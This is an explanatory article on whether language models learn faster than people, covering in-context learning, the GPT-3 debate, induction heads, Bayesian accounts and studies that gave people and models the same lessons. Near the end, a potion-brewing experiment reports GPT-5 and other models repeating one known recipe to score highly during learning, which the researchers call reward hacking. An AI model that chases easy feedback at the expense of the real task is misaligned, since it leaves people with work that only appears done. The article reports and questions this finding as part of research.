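# Where language models learn faster than people: learning from the prompt, remembering facts and breadth of knowledge

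## What it means to learn faster

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts how it will continue. Its developers train it on far more text than any person could read. After training, it can often pick up a new task from two or three examples, which seems at least as fast as human learning. Whether it is as fast depends partly on whether we count the training.

The model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine which token it rates as most likely to come next. GPT-3, which Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, has 175 billion weights. The weights start out random. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to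 reduce its errors. Fine-tuning continues the adjustment on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as a few thousand customer complaints, each labelled with the department that should handle it.

Developers normally freeze a model's weights after training, so a deployed model keeps nothing from its conversations with users. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, makes this point about Claude and GPT-4. During a conversation, the model can still draw on its context, which is all the text it can take into account while producing an answer. The context window is the maximum length of that text. GPT-3's was 2,048 tokens, or a few pages.

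A language model can often solve a new problem after seeing a few solved examples in its context. *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025) gives a toy case in which the context pairs "strawberry" with red and "banana" with yellow, and the model has to supply the colour for "plum". Researchers call this in-context learning when the model's weights stay the same, and in-weights learning when training changes them. The paper likens in-context learning to human working memory and in-weights learning to slow change in the synapses. Its human example is chess, where a beginner infers the knight's move quickly but may need years to learn to judge a complex position. People also tend to retain less of what they pick up quickly in working memory, and models retain even less of what they learn in context.

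### Four ways to count

"Faster" can refer to any of these:

- examples per task: how many worked examples a learner needs before it performs a new task to a given standard;
- exposures per fact: how many times it must meet a fact before it can recall that fact later;
- clock time: how long it takes from first sight of the material to a usable answer;
- total data: everything the learner has ever taken in, including all that came before the lesson.

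The usual technical term is sample efficiency, which means how few examples, exposures or actions a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. People apply it both to a single lesson and to a whole training history, and the same model can be efficient by one measure and inefficient by the other.

A person and a model are each given a 300-page manual for an unfamiliar machine. At 300 words a page, the manual has 90,000 words. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults read English non-fiction silently at 238 words a minute, or about four a second. At that rate, the person needs about six hours and twenty minutes without a break. A model's input speed varies with the hardware and the length of the text, but at 1,000 words a second, a figure assumed for illustration, it would process the manual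 in a minute and a half. That is about 250 times faster, provided the manual fits in the context window. GPT-3 would have had to process it in more than forty pieces, losing each one as it moved on to the next.

A person who reads a manual once still remembers some of it the next morning. A model given the same manual in its prompt retains none of it in a new conversation, so someone must paste the text in again or fine-tune the model on it, and fine-tuning may take more than one pass. Measured by how many exposures it takes to remember a fact, the person learns faster than the model does in ordinary use.

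Now suppose the manual defines an invented term once, and the person and the model must each use it correctly in a sentence. This could easily be a draw, since GPT-3 could do something equivalent with made-up words in 2020. If we compare total data instead, the person wins by a wide margin. An estimate from the forum debate described below is that GPT-3 was trained on roughly a thousand times as much text as someone reads by the age of twenty. Across the four comparisons, the model has one win, one draw and two losses.

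### The GPT-3 paper

A person can usually perform a new language task after a short instruction or a couple of demonstrations. Earlier language systems needed fine-tuning on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each new task. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" (Brown et al., 2020) tested whether GPT-3 could perform new tasks from the context alone, with no change to its weights. In the zero-shot condition, the model received only an instruction. The one-shot condition added one worked example, and the few-shot condition added as many as would fit in the context, typically 10 to 100.

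On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that GPT-3 had to answer from its weights, accuracy was 64.3 per cent with no examples in the prompt, 68.0 with one and 71.2 with several. The last figure matched or beat fine-tuned systems working under the same closed-book rule. The examples contained answers to other questions, so they can hardly have supplied the missing facts. The seven-point gain seems to have come from showing the model what kind of answer was expected.

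Other tasks provide better evidence of learning from the prompt. GPT-3 unscrambled words, removed stray symbols from them and did three-digit arithmetic, and larger models gained more from added examples than smaller ones did. But even with examples in the prompt, GPT-3 did little better than guessing on some tests of whether two sentences use a word in the same sense, or whether one sentence implies another.

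Brown and colleagues wrote that few-shot results might show a model learning a task from scratch or only recognising one it had seen in training, a caution missing from their title, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners". They thought the answer probably varied by task. A model must learn translation in pretraining, while tasks with nonsense words look more like learning something new. They also listed poor sample efficiency in pretraining among GPT-3's limitations. They thought one-shot tests, and sometimes zero-shot tests, gave the fairest comparison with people.

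### The argument that followed

Within days, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist took up the question of recognition in *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*. If the model really learned from the examples, its scores should keep rising with each added example. The blogger found only two charts in the GPT-3 paper that plotted performance against the number of examples. On the chart for SuperGLUE, a suite of language-understanding tests, scores rose with the first example and then stayed nearly flat.

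The blogger nostalgebraist also criticized the arithmetic test, in which OpenAI gave the model 50 correct sums before asking for the next. A system that already knows addition doesn't need these examples, and it is hard to see what the fiftieth could add to the first forty-nine. The examples might tell the model which of its existing skills to use, but in that case the experiment was a poor demonstration of learning. The test with invented words impressed nostalgebraist, who was puzzled that the paper made so little of it. By the blogger's count, OpenAI tried this test six times and the model succeeded every time. Six trials are too few to be strong evidence, but recognition alone is a weak explanation for success at this kind of task.

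In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the essayist Gwern took the opposite view of GPT-3. Gwern argued that text from the whole internet poses so many different problems that a model has to learn how to learn in order to predict it. On this view, the model gains useful prior assumptions that let it later learn from far fewer examples. Much of this is compatible with nostalgebraist's doubts, because a model would also need prior assumptions to recognise a familiar task quickly.

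In a later forum thread, *Is GPT-3 already sample-efficient?*, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how many times a fact must occur in the training data before GPT-3 can recall it. He tested this by asking the model who various people in his own circle were. It correctly identified several whose names returned about ten thousand search results, and he guessed that its training data held perhaps a hundred to a thousand mentions of each. Another participant then tried an Estonian politician with 33,000 results, whom GPT-3 described as a software developer. Search counts were evidently a poor proxy for how often a person appeared in the training data, particularly for people who are often discussed online.

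The most useful reply distinguished total efficiency from marginal efficiency. The commenter argued that GPT-3 was very inefficient in total because it needed over a thousand times as much text as a person could learn from in a lifetime, but that it could learn one more text-based task as easily as a person can. Kokotajlo accepted the distinction but disputed how the data was counted. He estimated that a twenty-year-old has read about 300 million tokens, against GPT-3's 300 billion, but has also heard speech and watched the equivalent of two decades of video. With those included, the human advantage was no longer obvious to him. He added that the brain is far larger than GPT-3, and that larger networks tend to need less data.

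One respondent gave Kokotajlo a good answer, writing that anyone who counts a person's whole experience as training data must also count everything the person can do with it, such as walking and handling objects, and that GPT-3 could do none of that. Kokotajlo replied that nobody had trained a brain-sized network on a human childhood, so nobody knew how it would turn out. He said he held his view loosely, and the thread did not settle the question.

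In a separate discussion of sample efficiency, Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training and a research fellow at Astera, asked people to reserve "learning" for updates to the weights, at least until someone justified the wider use more carefully. He suggested that what happens in the context might only point the model at a certain task. He believed that brains are more sample-efficient than any deep-learning model, but said his reasons were indirect and that he had seen no simple comparison that gave airtight evidence either way.

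Byrnes's later essay, *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), makes the objection more concrete. He imagines putting a giant textbook into a model's context without changing its weights. The textbook covers a whole new field of science, wildly unlike anything in the training data. Byrnes thinks the model would be unable to understand, criticise or build on the field. He adds that no set of notes can replace the twenty years in which a fifteen-year-old grows into an expert. He does allow that in-context learning can imitate a small number of weight updates. One reader asked why a system that stores new facts in a database and uses them later should not count as learning continually. Byrnes replied that people could call it what they liked, but it was still not what he meant.

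Byrnes's objection is partly about whether in-context learning should be called learning, and there his case is weaker. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) argues that it meets the mathematical definition. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) describes models picking up patterns from the prompt that they never saw in training, so the prompt must do more than point the model to a task it already has. Byrnes's empirical objection holds up better. De Wynter's large set of experiments, which controlled for memorisation and prompt wording, found that models have a limited ability to generalise to unseen tasks through in-context learning. The experiments did not test anything as long as Byrnes's textbook, so that prediction remains an opinion.

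### What a fair comparison must hold equal

A comparison of learning speed should first account for prior knowledge, which can completely change the result. One participant in Kokotajlo's thread observed that a newcomer to Pac-Man gets good within about ten games, but nobody can say how much of that skill the player had before the first game. Experimenters can check the effect of prior knowledge in networks. Russin and colleagues gave a network 32 examples of items sorted into two categories by a simple rule. With no earlier training, the network could not learn from the examples in its context. After practice on many other sorting tasks, a network of the same kind learned new ones from the context with its weights frozen. The number of examples a learner needs therefore depends on its prior knowledge as well as its learning speed, so the task should be one for which neither people nor models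 have prepared.

A fair comparison also requires the person and the model to get the same input. A model with the manual in its context can consult it during the test, as in an open-book exam, but a person who read the manual yesterday has to rely on memory. Either both should be able to look things up or neither should. Differences in feedback are easier to overlook. A person with a tutor can ask what they did wrong, while a prompt containing ten solved problems doesn't correct the model's mistakes, so the two haven't had the same instruction even if the problems were identical.

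The model and the person must then take the same test, and it must be new to both. OpenAI tried to remove test questions from GPT-3's training text, but a bug left some of them in, and retraining would have cost too much. For a quarter of the benchmarks, a deliberately cautious search flagged more than half of the examples as possibly overlapping with the training text. Removing the flagged examples barely changed most scores, which is reassuring about those benchmarks. The episode also shows how difficult it is to certify that a question is new to a model trained on much of the internet.

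Pretraining itself can't be part of such a comparison. At Brysbaert's reading speed, and on the cautious assumption that a token averages only half a word, a person would need about 1,200 years of reading day and night to get through 300 billion tokens. The starting points also differ, because a network begins with random weights and receives only text, while an infant begins with an evolved brain and can't be kept from seeing, hearing and touching things. Researchers can also check a result by training a second network from scratch, but they can't repeat a person's childhood. They can instead teach something new to an adult and an already pretrained model and measure learning from that point, as the controlled experiments with people and models do.

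## How a model learns from its prompt

Suppose a prompt gives a pretrained model examples of how two invented words are used: "horse: blick, hammer: toma, sparrow: blick, kettle: toma, otter:". Most readers would answer "blick", guessing that blick means an animal and toma a household object. A capable language model can give the same answer. The two words did not appear in its training data and its weights stay fixed while it processes the prompt, so anything it learns about them must come from the calculations it runs on the prompt. Researchers can now trace a good part of those calculations.

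### From the examples to the answer

Most current language models are transformers, networks that turn each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector at every position. Part of what it adds comes from attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head compares the current position with the positions before it, gives each one a weight, and adds up their contents in proportion to the weights. After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position, here the colon after "otter", with a stored vector for every token it can produce, and assigns higher probabilities to tokens whose vectors match better.

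A query is easiest to answer when it has already appeared in the prompt. If the prompt ended in "sparrow:" instead of "otter:", the model could copy the earlier answer. *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks* (Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield, 2026) traced how this works in a tiny transformer with two layers and one head in each. The first layer's head writes information about each item into the vector of its label, so the vector for "blick" also contains information about "sparrow". The second layer's head compares the query with the labels, finds the one whose vector contains matching information, and copies that label. Researchers call a head that copies this way an induction head.

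In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In small models, this measure improved when induction heads appeared during training.

But "otter" does not occur earlier in the prompt, so there is no answer to copy. The model needs to represent the task as a whole, roughly "name the category". Two research groups independently found a compact vector that does this, which one group called a task vector and the other a function vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes how to extract one by giving the model a few examples and reading off its internal vector at the last separator, such as the colon before the missing answer. When researchers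 add this vector to the model's calculations on a prompt without examples, the model can still perform the task.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two mechanisms in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. To find the heads that carry the task vector, they shuffled the labels in a prompt so that the examples no longer taught the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. After ranking the heads, they disabled some of each kind and tested the models on 19 language tasks with ten examples each.

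Disabling the task-vector heads did much more damage than disabling induction heads. In models with more than a billion weights, disabling the induction heads that didn't also carry task vectors did about as little harm as disabling random heads. Induction heads mattered more on the older measure, which is how much better a model predicts the 500th token than the 50th. Much of the disagreement among researchers came from using one name for these two abilities.

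Later results mostly fit this division. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) also found that few-shot accuracy depends more on task-vector heads, while the harm from removing induction heads grows as the text gets longer. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the main counterexample. On artificial token sequences, two small Qwen models fell to chance when the experimenters disabled all their induction heads, and a third, with 3 billion weights, did much worse. Those sequences gave the models no familiar task to recognise, which probably made copying more important.

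In the models whose training Yin and Steinhardt could trace, many task-vector heads started out as induction heads, and none changed in the opposite direction. Induction heads emerged at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and task-vector heads at around step 16,000. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that copying is a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes heads that are a plausible link between the two. These heads continue a pattern of abstract variables instead of a pattern of tokens. In the invented vocabulary, such a head would continue "animal, blick", while an ordinary induction head can only continue "sparrow, blick".

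### Weighing up possible tasks

None of this tells us how many examples a model should need. For that we can use the Bayesian account, which treats the prompt as evidence about which task the model faces. Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-in-context learning in large language models*, credit the idea to Xie and colleagues, who suggested that models infer hidden variables behind a text in order to predict its next words. The formula is:

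p(answer | query, context) = sum over tasks of p(answer | query, task) × p(task | context)

Each possible task implies a prediction, and the model averages these predictions, weighting each by the task's probability given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, this weight is proportional to the task's prior probability (its probability before any examples) multiplied by the probability the task gives to each label in the prompt.

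Two candidate tasks could explain the labels in the invented vocabulary. In the correct one, animals are blick and objects are toma, and each label follows this rule with probability 0.9, allowing for occasional mistakes. In the other, a coin toss decided each label, so each has probability 0.5. Every example that fits the correct rule therefore multiplies the odds in favour of that rule by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8.

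If the prior odds for the right rule are 1:9, three examples raise them to 5.8:9 and a fourth raises them to 10.5:9, making the right rule more likely than not. From prior odds of 1:99, seven examples give 61:99 and an eighth gives 110:99. Each tenfold drop in the prior odds adds about four examples to the number needed, so at 1:9,999 the model would need 16.

The model is still uncertain when the right rule overtakes its rival. Starting from odds of 1:9, the right rule reaches a probability of 54 per cent after four examples. The formula then gives "blick" as the answer for "otter" a probability of 0.54 × 0.9 + 0.46 × 0.5, or about 72 per cent, up from 54 per cent before any examples.

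How fast a model learns from its prompt therefore depends on which rules pretraining made likely. Of two models that are equally good at inference, one could need a single example of a task and the other sixteen, because they were trained on different texts. If pretraining left a rule with almost no prior probability, a model might appear unable to learn it.

Coda-Forno and colleagues found evidence that a version of GPT-3 shifts its priors from one task to the next. Their prompts described five machines that each turned an input number into an output number, and gave up to five input-output pairs per machine. Every machine followed a downward-sloping line, with slopes averaging -2 and intercepts averaging -100. At the start, GPT-3 tended to predict rising lines with positive values. After two machines it expected falling lines, and after three its expected intercept had moved towards -100.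 Even on the first machine, it predicted at least as well as a Bayesian regression program that had the advantage of assuming a straight line. But the Falcon and Llama 2 models they tried did not improve from one machine to the next, so a model can learn in context without adjusting its expectations in this way.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) used a formula for belief updating to predict how often a model would adopt reversed labels for financial news, such as calling good news negative. The predictions correlated at 0.96 with the model's behaviour on data not used to fit the formula. The model needed substantially more examples to reverse the labels than to adopt a persona, as one would expect if pretraining had made the reversal improbable.

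The simple Bayesian formula doesn't account for the order of examples, because multiplying the same probabilities in a different order gives the same product. But Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *The Dynamic Interplay Between In-Context and In-Weight Learning*, found that language models learned one task better in context when related examples came in blocks. A more elaborate Bayesian model could treat the order as further evidence, but it would need extra assumptions about what the order means, and the simple arithmetic above would no longer apply.

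### Learning as hidden gradient descent

Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the network's error. Von Oswald and colleagues, whose work Coda-Forno and colleagues summarise, argued that a transformer can perform the equivalent of these steps while it reads a prompt, without changing its actual weights.

The invented vocabulary can show why this is possible. Score blick as +1 and toma as -1, and let x stand for the vector of an item. Imagine a temporary model that predicts the score as w·x, with all its weights w at zero. After one step of gradient descent on the squared errors, with step size η, the weights are

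w = η × sum of (label score × item vector)

and the prediction for a new item is

η × sum of (label score × similarity between that item and the new one),

where similarity means the product of the two vectors. This is close to what an attention head does when it compares a query with earlier items and adds up their labels in proportion to the match. Suppose, for illustration, that "otter" has a similarity of 0.8 with "horse", 0.6 with "sparrow" and 0.1 with each of the two objects. With a step size of 1, the total is 0.8 + 0.6 - 0.1 - 0.1 = 1.2. The positive sign favours "blick".

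The best evidence for this account comes from transformers trained on such problems. Von Oswald and colleagues reported experimental support for it, and Garg and colleagues trained transformers to learn linear functions from a prompt about as well as the best standard method. These networks were trained on numerical problems, though, and a model trained on ordinary text may have developed different methods. The equation above matches only a simplified kind of attention. In standard attention, the weights are all positive and sum to one, so the negative scores for toma would have to come from elsewhere in the network.

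GPT-3 initially favors rising lines, which a temporary model that starts at zero would not do. The gradient account can explain this only if pretraining sets a different starting point, which would act much like a Bayesian prior.

The two accounts are largely compatible. When the task is to fit a line to noisy points, the Bayesian estimate is a compromise between the prior and the line that fits the points best. Gradient descent that starts from the prior and stops early also ends up between the two, so good performance on this kind of problem can't show which account is right. The Bayesian account is more useful for predicting how many examples a model will need, because it explicitly includes prior knowledge in the calculation. The gradient account offers a way that a network might do the arithmetic.

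### Recognising a task or learning one

Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned tasks from its examples or recognised tasks it already knew. One way to find out is to replace the correct labels in the examples with random ones. Min and colleagues (2022) did this and found that accuracy barely fell, as Coda-Forno and colleagues report. If a model still classifies film reviews correctly after seeing praise and criticism labelled at random, it can't have learned the classification from those labels. It must have used the examples to recognise which familiar task to perform.

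Reversing every label is a stricter test than assigning labels at random, as *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) explains. The experimenter still counts the true answer as correct when labels are random, but reversed labels require the model to answer "negative" for praise and "positive" for criticism, a rule it can only get from the prompt.

Small models have given mixed results on the stricter test. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models followed the reversed labels in 51.6 per cent of cases on one set of film reviews and 52.6 per cent on another. Both sets had two possible labels, so random guessing would have done about as well. The examples disrupted the models' usual behaviour without teaching them the new rule. But in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, all the models, including some with little more than a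 billion weights, learned reversed labels on one group of tasks. Models that relied on attention gained most from additional examples.

Model size alone therefore can't explain the failures. The strength of the prior may explain part of the difference. Pretraining ties "positive" firmly to praise, and a few examples may not be enough to break that connection. An invented word such as "blick" has no comparable meaning, so it should be easier to assign to a new category.

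*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) looked for the two processes inside models. It defined task recognition as identifying the possible labels and task learning as using the examples to match inputs to labels. In the invented vocabulary, task recognition limits the answer to blick or toma, and task learning chooses blick for the otter.

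The researchers ranked the heads of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model by how much they contributed to each process, then disabled the top 3 per cent. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that used a label from the prompt fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 20. Without the learning heads, the model still mostly used those labels, but its accuracy fell by about 30 per cent. The researchers then scrambled the letters of the example texts, so that the examples contained no mapping to learn. Disabling the learning heads now made almost no difference, while disabling the recognition heads still greatly worsened performance.

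The top 10 per cent of induction heads ranked, on average, at about the top 20 per cent for recognition but only the top 50 per cent for learning. So induction heads seem mainly to supply the set of possible answers, while other heads do more to select among them.

Yang and colleagues use "learning" more broadly than the debate over GPT-3 does. Under their definition, a model that matches praise to "positive" is learning the task, even if it acquired the connection in pretraining. Their experiments show that models handle the label set and the mapping separately, but not that the mapping is new to the model. Reversed labels or invented rules are better tests of that.

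### Which training data produce the ability

It isn't obvious why predicting the next token should teach a network to learn from examples. According to *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Chan and colleagues (2022) found that in-context learning depends on statistical features of language such as burstiness, the tendency of words to occur in clusters. A minor politician's name may appear ten times in one article and almost nowhere else. To predict the later mentions, a network benefits more from using the earlier part of the article than from storing the name in its weights.

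Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield tested how training data affects learning in 530 people and in small transformers. In the version for people, each trial showed a ring of seven pictures and seven digits around a central picture, which also appeared in the ring. The correct digit was always three steps clockwise from that picture's place in the ring. Participants could learn the correct digits from feedback either by finding this rule, which the researchers count as in-context learning, or by memorising the digit for each picture, which they count as in-weights learning.

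In one group, the middle picture was different in each of the 150 training trials. In another, the same picture was in the middle in 139 of the 150. Both groups did well in training, so the researchers needed separate tests to find out what they had learned. They used new pictures to test the rule and old pictures with no copy in the ring to test memory. Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time.

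| Training pictures | Learner | Accuracy using the rule | Accuracy from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| All different | People | 85.7% | 7.3% |
| All different | Transformers | Nearly 100% | About chance |
| Mostly one picture | People | 17.0% | 97.4% |
| Mostly one picture | Transformers | About chance | Nearly 100% |

In both people and transformers, diverse data favoured in-context learning and repetitive data favoured in-weights learning. Hardly any learner acquired both skills from either kind of data alone. With a half-and-half mixture in random order, 17 of 50 people and 31 of 50 transformers learned both.

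People's method was also similar to the transformer's. In a separate experiment, people had to move a small clear window over a blurred screen to see the pictures. Those who had trained on diverse pictures usually moved it to the copy of the middle picture and then to the digit three steps away. These moves resemble the induction mechanism's two operations, which are matching an item and linking it to its label. However, the transformer links every picture with its digit at once, while people linked only the pair they needed.

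The order of training affected people and transformers differently. People who saw the diverse trials first were later better at using the rule than people who saw the repetitive trials first, and both groups remembered the repeated pictures equally well. The evidence for this gain was moderate, as the data were about five times as likely if the order mattered as if it didn't. Transformers didn't benefit from either order. They learned the strategy that suited the first half of training and lost it during the second.

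The researchers trained these two-layer networks from scratch on 640,000 sequences, while each person completed 150 trials. They caution that larger scale and pretraining could change how a model settles on a strategy. The result is good evidence that people and transformers respond alike to diversity and repetition, but weaker evidence about how a pretrained language model would respond to an ordered course of training.

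Russin and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of learning compete because training changes the weights in response to errors. When a network can work out the answer from its context, it makes few errors, so its weights barely change and it retains little. The weights change more when the network can't work out the answer, because its errors are larger.

They tested this on their sorting networks, which could learn new simple rules from context after practice. When category membership depended on two features together, in-context learning failed and the networks had to learn by changing their weights. Training on all of one category and then all of the other made the network forget the first, so mixing the examples worked better. People show a similar pattern, learning simple rules better from blocks of related examples and more complicated categories better from a mixture. The match is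 less impressive for the simple rules, because the researchers had given the networks blocked examples during practice, which taught them to prefer blocks.

Only people gained from an ordered curriculum in the picture experiment, but transformers can learn to use one when each prompt contains the whole curriculum. Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, trained transformers on sequences that gave examples of two simple functions and then of the two combined. The trained models could often solve new combinations before they saw any example of the combined function. Models trained on the same functions, but never with the simple and combined versions in one sequence, made more errors. When the prompt began with the wrong simple functions, most versions of the curriculum-trained model failed, which suggests they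 were using the earlier examples.

### When more examples help

In the Bayesian calculation, each example that fits the right task helps less once that task has become probable, and an extra example should at worst be redundant. Real models can perform worse when the prompt contains more examples.

Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*, gave four small open models different numbers of solved maths problems. Accuracy rose with the first examples, peaked and then declined. The researchers also gave up to 1,300 examples to two Qwen2.5 models designed for very long contexts, with 7 and 14 billion weights. Performance dropped sharply beyond 900 examples, though less so for the larger model. Hu and colleagues concluded that language models learn well from a few examples but not from many.

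In their comparison, three examples in the prompt worked as well as fine-tuning on 5,000 examples. With more data, fine-tuning kept improving while prompting got worse, so the best method depended on how much data they had.

The other half may depend on the choice of task. The models already knew a lot of mathematics, and the examples probably served mainly to show them what kind of answer to give. After that, hundreds more solutions could add little except length. Hu and colleagues suggest that so much material may exceed what attention can handle or interfere with generalisation. When labels were reversed, however, the model had to overcome an existing association, and additional examples continued to help. The decline on maths problems therefore doesn't rule out that models can benefit from many examples of an unfamiliar rule.

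Newer models may also behave differently. Hu and colleagues separately tested models on games, giving them the rules, some advice and three earlier games in their context. Qwen3-14B won 60 per cent of its games, against 47 per cent for the older Qwen2.5-14B. Some of that gain may come from playing better in general rather than from learning more from the prompt, and three earlier games are far fewer than 900 examples. The many-shot test included no models with more than 14 billion weights, so its 900-example threshold may not hold for the much larger models of 2026.

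## People and models given the same lessons

Few researchers have taught people and language models the same new material and then given both the same test. The picture experiment came close, but its tiny transformers had no pretraining.

### A ranking of chess players

Han and McClelland (2025), in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, taught people and three language models an invented ranking of five famous men by their skill at chess: Einstein, Elvis Presley and the American presidents Lincoln, Roosevelt and Kennedy. The learners knew the names but couldn't answer from prior knowledge, because there is no accepted fact about which of these men played better chess.

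Each lesson was a true-or-false statement about two neighbours in the ranking. If Lincoln came first, Einstein second and Kennedy third, the learner might see "Lincoln is better than Einstein" (true) and "Lincoln is worse than Einstein" (false), always with Lincoln's name first. Five men make four neighbouring pairs, and each pair had two lessons, for a total of eight. The test covered all ten pairs in both orders. It included reversals, such as "Einstein is worse than Lincoln", and chains, such as "Lincoln is better than Kennedy". The researchers arranged the names so that every chain also required at least one reversal.

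The researchers recruited 72 people online. Each person went through the eight lessons twenty times and saw the correct answer after every mistake. The researchers taught DeepSeek 67B, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B in two ways. In one, they fine-tuned the model on the lessons for 75 passes. In the other, they left its weights unchanged and put five repetitions of the lessons, with the correct answers, in its context.

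Models with the lessons in context passed 90 per cent accuracy on them within two repetitions. People took ten on average, and fine-tuned models took 35, though different fine-tuning settings might have lowered that number.

People did best on the test. Their accuracy was 90 per cent when the ranking put Einstein above Presley, as most of us would expect, and 86 per cent when it put Presley above Einstein. The fine-tuned models scored 79 and 73 per cent. They answered every original lesson correctly but did no better than chance on the reversals, a weakness that "Facts that are stored but cannot be used" explains. Models that learned in context did better than the fine-tuned ones but worse than people. They did particularly badly on chains that skipped one or two men when Presley ranked above Einstein. They had all the lessons in front of them during the test, while people had to work from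 memory.

The human scores leave out the slowest learners. Han and McClelland excluded anyone who got less than 80 per cent of the lessons right over the last four repetitions, which removed 18 of the 72 people and none of the model runs. If those 18 had stayed in and scored 50 per cent on the test by guessing, the human averages would have fallen to about 83 and 75 per cent, still ahead of the fine-tuned models but by much less.

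A second claim, that prior expectations influence models more than they influence people, has weaker support. When Presley was ranked above Einstein, the fine-tuned models scored about six points lower and people about five. The drop was statistically significant for the models, which the researchers could run many times, but not for the 54 remaining people. Han and McClelland acknowledge that a larger sample might show the effect in people too.

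After the test, the researchers asked participants whether they had kept an explicit ranking in mind. Of the 54, 29 said they had done so to a high degree during the lessons, and 37 during the test, although nobody had suggested it. Those who reported a ranking scored about ten percentage points higher than the others and answered faster, especially on chains. These are self-reports, and people who had learned the material well may have found it easier to recall having a ranking. But a ranking would explain the speed, since a person who has all five names in order can read off any answer without combining separate lessons.

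The researchers then gave Llama 3.1 the finished ranking as a single line of text, and it answered almost perfectly. When they gave it only the individual lessons needed for each question, it did about as well as people who hadn't built a ranking. So the model could reason with a ranking but didn't build one from the lessons, even when the prompt asked it to think before answering.

All three models date from 2023 or 2024, and developers have since trained models to reason at much greater length. A current model might well write out the ranking for itself, which would remove most of the human advantage over in-context learning, but the experiment did not test this.

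### Choosing what to practise

In the chess experiment, the researchers chose the lessons. Learners outside a laboratory often have to decide what to practise, and a bad choice can make a fast learner look slow. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared the choices made by 175 people and five models in a game about brewing potions.

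The game has six potions, each with a fixed recipe of two or four ingredients in a particular order. On every turn, the player picks a potion, adds ingredients and finds out whether the recipe was right. Players start with twelve practice turns, two for each potion, followed by 144 turns on which they choose any potion they like. They then take an unannounced test in which they have to make each potion four times without feedback. People received no extra pay or course credit for learning the recipes.

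Each model played a text version 50 times. The models' context contained every earlier turn, so they could look up any recipe they had found, while people had to remember theirs. One of the models, Centaur, was fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. The table gives average scores.

| Player | Correct during learning | Correct on the surprise test | Turns repeating the previous potion |
|---|---|---|---|
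| People | 40% | 64% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% |

GPT-5 was right more than twice as often as people during learning, but about a third as often on the test. A player could produce this pattern by finding one recipe and repeating it. There are only twelve ways to choose two of four ingredients in order, so a player who never repeats a failed attempt will find a two-ingredient recipe after 5.5 failures on average. If the player then brews that potion for the rest of the 144 turns, about 96 per cent of the turns will succeed. But all six potions come up equally often on the test, so a player who knows only one recipe will score about 17 per cent, apart from lucky guesses.

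GPT-5's median test score was 17 per cent. Its median score during learning was 100 per cent, which a player can reach by finding one recipe in the practice turns and repeating it. Someone who guesses without repeating a failed attempt has about a 60 per cent chance of finding at least one recipe during those turns.

A player who investigates every potion gets the opposite pattern of scores. In Molinaro and colleagues' example game, two potions need four ingredients each, which can go in 24 orders, and the other four potions need only two. Finding all six recipes by systematic trial takes about 45 failed attempts. A player who made no other mistakes would be right on 69 per cent of the learning turns and 100 per cent of the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost the same, with 70 and 99 per cent. People made many more mistakes while learning, but by the end they knew the equivalent of about four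 of the six recipes.

The learning score is therefore a poor measure of how much a player has learned, because players can score higher by avoiding anything new. The test is a better measure of knowledge, although the models' low scores on it reflect their choices more than their ability to learn. The prompt described a game about creating potions and didn't tell the models to find all six recipes, so repeating a potion that works was one reasonable way to play. Molinaro and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the model exploits a known solution to get positive feedback. The term is strong for a game that offered no reward, but people had no reward either and most still explored. Telling GPT-5 about the test at the start would show whether it could learn the other recipes when it had a reason to.

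The researchers tried other changes. Asking GPT-5 to reason step by step raised its learning score to 99 per cent but its test score only to 32, and telling it to act like a human participant made almost no difference. Replacing the potions with invented words gave similar results for most models. But when the game was about acrobatic moves, Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores rose from 7 to 45 per cent during learning and from 16 to 36 per cent on the test.

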